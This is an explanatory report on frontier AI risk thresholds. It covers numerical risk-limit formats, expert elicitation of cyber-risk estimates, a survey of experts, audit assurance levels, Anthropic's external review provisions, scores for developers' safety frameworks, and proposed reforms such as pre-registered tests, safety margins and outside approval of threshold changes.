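A limit can take several mathematical forms. In the table, *D* is a number of deaths, and the letters on the right of each formula are the values somebody has to choose.

| Form | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | P(at least *D* deaths in a year) ≤ *p* | A disaster of a given size must be rarer than *p*. |
| Maximum increase | P(with the model) − P(without it) ≤ *i* | The model may add only so much to the existing risk. |
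| Expected harm | Sum of (probability × deaths) ≤ *h* | Average deaths per year must stay below *h*. |
| Frequency curve | F(*D*) ≤ *k* ÷ *D*ᵃ for every *D* | The more people an event kills, the rarer it must be. |

Whether a model passes can depend on how the limit is expressed. Suppose one model has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, and another helps hackers disrupt hospitals, which kills 10 people every year. Both cause 10 expected deaths per year, so both fail if the limit is one expected death per year. Both pass if the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a thousand deaths or more, the first because the attack is unlikely enough and the second because it kills fewer than a thousand people.

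A frequency curve can distinguish between the two models. Regulators often draw one on what they call an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths along one axis and the yearly frequency of events at least that deadly along the other. If *a* is 1, an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Dutch rule for nuclear plants, which Koessler and colleagues describe, in effect sets *a* at 2:

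- 10 deaths: 1 in 100,000 per year
- 100 deaths: 1 in 10 million per year
- 1,000 deaths: 1 in a billion per year

Under this steeper curve, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer. The curve reflects a particular dislike of large disasters, which is a value judgment that engineering cannot settle.

Limits on the increase in risk need an absolute figure, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also need a baseline. If the baseline includes every model already on the market, and each release may add 0.1 percentage points, 20 releases could add two percentage points without any developer breaking the rule. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of comparison a "slippery slope", especially for models with public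 weights, which nobody can withdraw.

The regulator must also specify which events count together. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which hardly changed the total of 90. But if each scenario has its own limit of 30 in a million and developers define the scenarios, a developer could pass by dividing one risk of 50 in a million into two of 25.

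### Figures that people have proposed

Very few people have proposed a numerical risk limit for frontier AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, gives the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The paper uses this figure only to illustrate the format. It would be a loose limit in practice, since a 10% yearly chance adds up to about 65% over ten years, and it would not distinguish a broken pump at one waterworks from a national blackout.

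Raman and colleagues at Berkeley go into more detail about which outcomes are intolerable but leave the numbers blank. They cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination, and suggest wordings such as a speedup of AI research by "y%" with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control. Their weapons threshold is a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. They define "substantial" as greater than detectable, so a reviewer faces much the same problem as with "significantly help". More concretely, they advise leaving a margin of safety, for example by setting a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

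A regulator could copy a numerical limit from another industry, but these limits vary enormously. According to a review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects many such limits, including one in ten million per year for the most serious kind of structural failure in a US hospital, and argues that the tolerance for risks to all of humanity should be considerably stricter than for the collapse of a skyscraper. That value judgment is hard to dispute, but it makes the measurement problem worse, because the smaller the limit, the harder it is to show that a model meets it.

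Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve developers' frameworks and gave each less than 25% for defining a risk tolerance. They argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. An explicit number would also make it obvious if the developer later accepted more risk.

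### One limit, opposite verdicts

The yearly harm from one kind of attack is roughly the number of attackers times how often each one tries, how likely a try is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. Suppose a developer and a critic agree on this formula and on a limit of 10 expected deaths per year, but their estimates of each of the four quantities differ tenfold.

| Factor | Developer | Critic |
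|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try | 1 | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **0.1** | **1,000** |

The two results differ by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. The developer's result is one hundredth of the limit, while the critic's is 100 times the limit. By the critic's figures, safeguards would have to prevent 99% of the harm to bring it down to 10 deaths, while by the developer's figures the model needs no safeguards. A reviewer could not easily call either of them unreasonable, because no single estimate in the table is obviously wrong.

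The example somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since it combines all the low values and all the high ones. If the four errors were unrelated, and every value in each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there would be a 90% chance that the true figure was between about 1 and 90 deaths per year. That range still extends well above and below the limit. The errors may well be related, however. Someone who thinks few groups want to attack may also think those groups are incompetent, and a developer with a product to release has a reason to choose the lower value every time.

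A tenfold range for a single factor is realistic. Even after the laboratory trial, the upper end of the interval for the ratio of success rates was about 11 times the lower end.

### Asking experts for the numbers

SaferAI tried to estimate such factors for hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack, such as phishing by amateurs or espionage by a state's best hackers. Every model multiplies the same four factors and measures harm in dollars per year. To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into steps from a standard catalog of hackers' tactics and multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds if the one before it did. Small disagreements about these probabilities can therefore make a large difference to the result.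 Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an attacker a 35% chance overall, while ten at 80% give 11%.

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI and then asked how it would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. An earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried the approach on a single factor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the protocol that the method follows. Experts make estimates alone, discuss them together and then revise them alone. For each number, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

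Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts worked on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, because it alone could require 50 such estimates from each person. For the other eight attacks, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

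The human experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average reported wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. On this measure, where 1 means a perfect match, the experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

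The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high. A developer that wanted a low number could therefore get one by using simulated experts, which are also cheaper and faster, without changing any assumptions about its model.

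The results suggested that the best AI of the time raised the risk for seven of the nine attacks and lowered it for ransomware against large companies and for espionage. According to the simulated experts, clumsy AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which by itself lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent reduction in risk probably came from an error in the method.

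The numbers are also old. The best AI in the study could solve about half of one benchmark and an eighth of the other, and OpenAI's tests of Astra show how far AI hacking abilities have come since. The risk models leave out safeguards and better defenses, so they estimate the risk before precautions, while a limit would normally apply to the risk that remains after them. Murray and colleagues do not recommend basing decisions on the exact figures. They published them so that experts could find out where they disagree. The study works well for that purpose, because a reviewer who learned that a dispute was mostly about the number of attackers would know which evidence to look for next.

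### What 166 experts thought of risk limits

The OECD and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere surveyed experts about thresholds in the autumn of 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

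| Statement (paraphrased) | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a limit. | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. | 1.23 |
| Risk limits should inform decisions about release. | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds. | 1.08 |
| Risk limits should help set capability thresholds. | 0.56 |
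| A strict rule should forbid releasing a model that exceeds a risk limit. | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds. | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds. | −1.43 |

The experts wanted risk limits to count but had no shared view on whether they should be binding. This fits the caution of Koessler and colleagues, but the survey only weakly supports their main recommendation, which is to use risk limits to set capability thresholds. Participants from companies were neutral on or slightly opposed to a very similar statement (−0.08), while the others mostly agreed with it (0.70).

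Expert opinion, other industries' limits and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6 as ways to choose a limit. Yet the participants tended to agree (0.82) that limits from other industries might not suit AI. They agreed more firmly that there should be one level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it needs no further attention (0.91). Between those levels, developers would have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle that British law applies to workplaces.

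The survey had no questions about whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Schuett also helped write the proposal for risk limits, so the survey is not an entirely independent check on it. In a separate public consultation, which drew 45 responses, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

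### Is AI enough like a reactor?

Much of the dispute is about whether lessons from nuclear power and aviation apply to frontier AI. According to the summit account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants said that they do not, because frontier AI is new, changes constantly, has little history of accidents and can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* adds that early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods and accept criticism, which led to better estimates and safer plants. This is a strong argument for starting to estimate AI risk, but a weaker one for trusting the first estimates enough to approve a model.

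Attackers are a harder problem than novelty because, unlike a faulty reactor pump, a hacker might read the safety analysis and look for the step that the analysts thought unlikely. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Clop was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. An accurate estimate for the old method could miss the new one. Analysts can update their models, but usually only after the attackers have changed methods. The comparison with aviation is better for accidents that involve no attacker, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, because developers can count those and learn from near misses.

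The variety of uses is less of an obstacle. A law could count only deaths and damage from single large events to which the model directly contributed, and ignore remote effects such as lost jobs. Koessler and colleagues suggest this kind of restriction. The restriction would make the limit less complete, but a reviewer could say plainly what was left out.

Critics also worry that a number will look more scientific than it is. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that regulators shouldn't ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and would rather have developers be very cautious than calculate precisely. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* answers that words only hide the number. It describes a typical argument between two people about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. One thinks a catastrophe is quite likely and the other puts the chance at 5%,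 but their real disagreement is about whether 5% is acceptable. A capability threshold would have hidden that disagreement. Both concerns are reasonable, and publishing the range along with the best guess would address part of each.

Campos and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues both think regulators should choose the limit, because a developer gains from a risk that other people bear. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and want universities and civil society to take part as well. But a national regulator would be accepting risks on behalf of people in other countries, some of which could recover much less easily from the same attack. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public, publish their own limits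 and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. A limit chosen by a developer would be no more neutral than its other thresholds, but it would be easier to criticize.

The researchers also disagree about what the number should reflect, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Koessler and colleagues think that whoever sets a limit should weigh a technology's benefits and allow more risk from a more useful one. Raman and colleagues think that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk.

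### Checking the estimate or the reasoning

A reviewer usually cannot check the estimated chance of a rare catastrophe against observed events. Showing with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The reviewer can instead check the evidence for each factor in the estimate, and some factors have much better evidence than others.

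| Factor | Evidence a reviewer could examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Police and intelligence records | Governments keep most of them secret. |
| Attempts per attacker | Reports of past attacks | Failed attempts seldom become public. |
| Chance of success | Benchmarks and trials with people | The tasks are harmless substitutes. |
| Harm per success | Losses in past attacks | The worst cases have no precedent. |

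The last row matters because a limit on expected harm depends heavily on rare, very damaging attacks, for which there is the least evidence. In the SaferAI study, a few extremely high values pulled the average of the human experts' estimates of total risk above the middle half of the distribution.

Risk estimates are easier to check for common crimes. Ransomware attacks are frequent, so if a risk model predicts a 50% rise in successful attacks next year, a reviewer can check that prediction, at least roughly, once the year is over. Several accurate predictions would be a reason to trust the method for ransomware, but a much weaker reason to trust it for biological weapons, where the reviewer could judge only whether the reasoning was sound and the inputs were honest.

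Good procedures can make a dishonest or wishful estimate harder to produce. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to different assessors, so that one estimates the chance that attackers obtain a pathogen and another the chance that they manage to release it. One optimistic assessor could then no longer choose low values for every step. A regulator could also require that the top of the plausible range, rather than the best guess, stay below the limit. In the example with four factors, the developer would then have to show why the critic's estimate of 1,000 deaths was too high, and better evidence about any one factor would help it do so.

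A developer could also commit to some of its estimates before it tests a model. The number of groups already trying to build a weapon and the number of deaths a successful attack would cause need not depend on the model's test results. With both figures on record, a reviewer would notice if the developer halved them just after the model turned out to be twice as helpful to attackers.

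## What can outside reviewers check now, and what would let them check more?

Outside reviewers can already check a developer's facts and procedures without an agreed limit on risk. How much anyone can trust the reviewers' findings depends mostly on how much the developer lets them see. But with access alone, reviewers can't determine how much risk is acceptable or stop a developer from moving a threshold.

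### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues describe in detail how auditors could do this work. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a false impression of the developer. For example, an auditor might approve the public version of a model and never see an internal version with wider permissions, or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit ended.

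The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice |
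| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of computation, staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision | The company has hidden no large training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
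| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of the second level, including staff interviews and data on computation, although METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but they are frank about what each kind of audit would miss.

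An auditor at a higher level can be more certain of the facts but still lacks a criterion for judging them. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out tampering with a trial's results and still not know whether the model "significantly" helped.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, and that regulations contain few substantive standards because they mostly require companies to have a policy. They mention proposals for governments to set a level of risk and for private institutions to find efficient ways to stay below it, but they do not recommend a particular solution.

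They also suggest judging the quality of audits partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A regulator could test a threshold the same way before relying on it. If five competent teams received Anthropic's evidence on novel weapons and split three to two on whether the threshold had been crossed, its wording would need more work.

### Anthropic's two kinds of outside review

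Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for an external review of the company's risk reports and a separate review of its compliance. The review of the risk reports is much closer to a judgment about danger.

| | Review of a risk report | Compliance review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the company's reasoning sound, and does the reviewer agree with its claims about risk? | Did the company follow the policy's main procedures? |
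| When | If the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | About once a year |
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic |
| What the reviewer receives | The report, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons, and some answers to questions | Not specified |
| What the public receives | The reviewer's written findings, without confidential details | Not specified |

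The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board. Unless the trust asks for a review, the requirement depends on two judgments. The first is whether the model is "highly capable", which it is if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared in November that this threshold had been met because of what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies. The second is whether the redactions are significant, which they are if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust thinks that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions.

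Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. It let METR review its February and August reports before making that determination, and METR publicly criticized the February report's reasoning.

The policy bars organizations with a financial interest in Anthropic from doing the review. Individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest either, or close personal ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on it and similar companies. This condition is weak, since a firm that earned 90% of its revenue from AI developers could meet it. Brundage and colleagues write that in other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides 10 or 15% of its fees. They think frontier AI may need a higher limit because auditors have so few potential clients there.

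A critical review would come too late to change Anthropic's current decision about its models, though it could influence the next one. Anthropic sends out the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and decided what to do about the models. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later.

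Reviewers have more freedom in what they publish. They must protect confidential information, but they may criticize the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. They also assess the redactions, including whether any redacted material matters to a disagreement, so readers can learn when something important is missing even if they can't learn what it is.

Williams and Freund point out that the risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Reviewers with such access could find evidence that the company had not thought to include or preferred to leave out.

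The annual compliance review is narrower and, under the policy, will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether Anthropic published a risk report within six months of the last one, or whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. Two reviewers would nearly always agree on the answers. But the policy only requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, so the company would comply even if its conclusion were wrong.

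### Grading twelve frameworks

Outsiders can also compare developers' frameworks without private access. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and weighted the criteria within each area by their own view of what matters most.

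| | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Median developer | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The last row describes an imaginary framework that combines the best passage from any developer on each criterion. Even this framework would earn only 51% of the available points, but that is nearly three times the median score, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

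Which company ranks first depends on how the four areas are weighted. If the analysis of risks made up half of the total score and the other three areas a sixth each, OpenAI would lead with about 32% to Anthropic's 30%. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

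One objection to the study is that AI developers cannot yet do what airlines and nuclear plants do, and the scores partly support it. The best possible score for governance is 75%, and companies have long known how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit. For analyzing risks it is only 28%, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods, so a low score there may reflect the state of the science more than a developer's carelessness. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Treating 18% as a failing grade would be unfair to a developer, but the number is still useful for comparing developers and tracking changes.

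A good score also does not show that a developer's models are safe. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is adequate or kept. A developer could earn points for a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for a commitment it does not keep. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Conversely, a company with excellent but undocumented practices would score badly.

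Frameworks also change after they are graded. The study gave all twelve developers 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but it assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 might earn some points for the freedom it gives reviewers.

### Fixing tests and wording in advance

Developers could make their thresholds harder to manipulate by choosing tests and cutoff scores before they see a model's results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits, and scientists do something similar when they register a study in advance. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the cutoff, and so appearing safe, on each of five independent tests. If the developer has to name the decisive test beforehand, the model has a 20% chance of wrongly appearing safe. If the developer can pick the best-looking result afterward, that chance rises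 to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if no score is falsified.

Having developers commit to a test in advance mainly helps neutrality. It also helps reliability, because a second reviewer would know which result was supposed to count. If the test turns out to be broken or too easy, the developer could report the planned result, explain the flaw and add a better test. If a test is too sensitive to publish, the developer could leave a sealed copy with a reviewer. But a developer could still choose an easy test in advance, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures of success.

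Reviewers could follow changes to the thresholds more easily if developers gave advance notice and published redlines, which are copies with the changes marked. Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, and it now provides redlines for every version since 3.1. It could still loosen a threshold and rely on the new wording the same day.

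Some changes are easy to miss without such help. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and found that a threshold for speeding up AI research no longer gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates". It also no longer named the internal councils that reviewed decisions.

A 30-day notice period would improve understandability, because people who rely on a threshold would learn what was changing and could object. It would also improve neutrality a little by preventing last-minute changes. Redlines take almost no effort to produce, but a waiting period could delay an urgent improvement, so stricter rules should take effect immediately. If a change is stricter in one way and looser in another, like Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons, the developer should have to wait. Redlines also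 can't show when a developer interprets unchanged text differently. Developers could record such changes in a published, dated list of their interpretations, which would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Developers could also judge each model by the framework wording in force when they began testing it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI had not adopted those thresholds as final, so it did not necessarily break a promise. But if they had been in force when testing began, this rule would have required xAI to judge Grok 4 by them.

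The rule's benefit is again neutrality, but it does not make a bad threshold more relevant. It could hold a model to wording that everyone now considers mistaken. A developer might also rush to begin testing before a stricter version took effect, although applying the stricter of the two versions would prevent that. Reviewers would need a dated record of the first test, since developers often test early versions of a model while training continues.

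### Safety margins

A safety margin makes a developer act before its model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. This mainly helps completeness, because the margin allows for abilities that the tests failed to bring out and for improvements after testing. It does not make reviewers agree more often, because they would instead disagree about models near the new, lower threshold, where a mistake would be less dangerous.

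The right size for a margin depends on how fast models improve. With the growth rates from Anthropic's own example, 9-fold a year normally and 81-fold at a doubled pace, the sixfold buffer that the company dropped in 2024 would have lasted this long:

- At the normal pace, 9ᵗ = 6, so *t* ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months.
- At the doubled pace, 81ᵗ = 6, so *t* ≈ 0.41 years, or about five months.

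A fixed margin would therefore give half as much warning at the doubled pace. A developer could instead define the margin by time, for example by acting when it expects to reach the threshold within ten months. But a reviewer would then have to check a forecast, which is harder than checking a ratio.

Margins impose safeguards on models that may be harmless, so customers may lose useful answers and a release may come later than it needed to. Anthropic was reasonably unsure how large its buffer should be, but that uncertainty is also a reason to choose a larger one.

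### Thresholds from an outside body

An outside body could set thresholds for every developer. This would improve neutrality more than any of the other reforms, because developers would no longer write the standards used to review their own models. It would also improve understandability, since legislators and customers could compare models against the same thresholds. If the body were a recognized group of experts with a transparent process, accountants would also presume its criteria suitable, as long as they were relevant.

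Anthropic, which also wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, suggests that auditors and standards organizations could start doing this under voluntary arrangements.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body with the narrower task of overseeing the auditors. They model it on the US board that supervises auditors of listed companies, which was created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The new body would be a nonprofit able to pay more than the government does. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Legislators could also give it the job of setting thresholds, though it would need specialists in weapons and hacking as well as auditing.

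An outside body would probably know less than developers about the newest models and take longer to react. The AI industry could also gain too much influence over it. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues suggest filling many of its board seats with people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint members. Even a well-designed standard needs independent checking, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

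### Letting someone else approve changes

Fixed criteria could lock in poor tests. Many benchmarks have become too easy for models within a year or two, while traditional standards can take years to update. A regulator that still required the biology tests of 2024 would now learn very little from them. Developers may also learn to satisfy a test without reducing the danger it is meant to detect. Anthropic found that its old requirement to test every three months led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

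This is a good argument for allowing tests to change, but it doesn't justify giving the developer the final say. The developer could propose a change, and someone else could approve it. The approver would see the old and new versions, the reason for the change and any evidence for it. To avoid bias, the approver could decide before learning how the latest model had scored.

Suppose a developer wants to replace a saturated biology quiz with a laboratory trial. The approver could agree within days, because the quiz no longer distinguishes between models and the trial is closer to the real danger. Now suppose the developer wants to raise the danger threshold from 60% to 70% a week after a model scored 65%. The approver could ask for evidence that predates the score and keep the 60% threshold for that model in the meantime.

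At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust must approve the choice of external reviewers, but it does not have to approve changes to thresholds. Letting it veto any loosening of a threshold would be a modest first step. An approver outside the company would be more independent, if the company could not easily replace it after an unwelcome decision.

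Outside approval would take time and money, and a slow or poorly informed approver could block good changes. A two-week deadline would limit the delay, and publishing the reasons for each decision would help readers notice an approver that agreed to everything. Brundage and colleagues recommend durable goals with practices that can evolve, which suggests treating thresholds and tests differently. An auditor could approve new tests quickly, while changing the dangerous ability that a threshold describes would require a slower and more public decision. Anthropic could then have replaced its saturated biology questions within weeks, but it would have needed the slower outside approval to reword its threshold for novel weapons.
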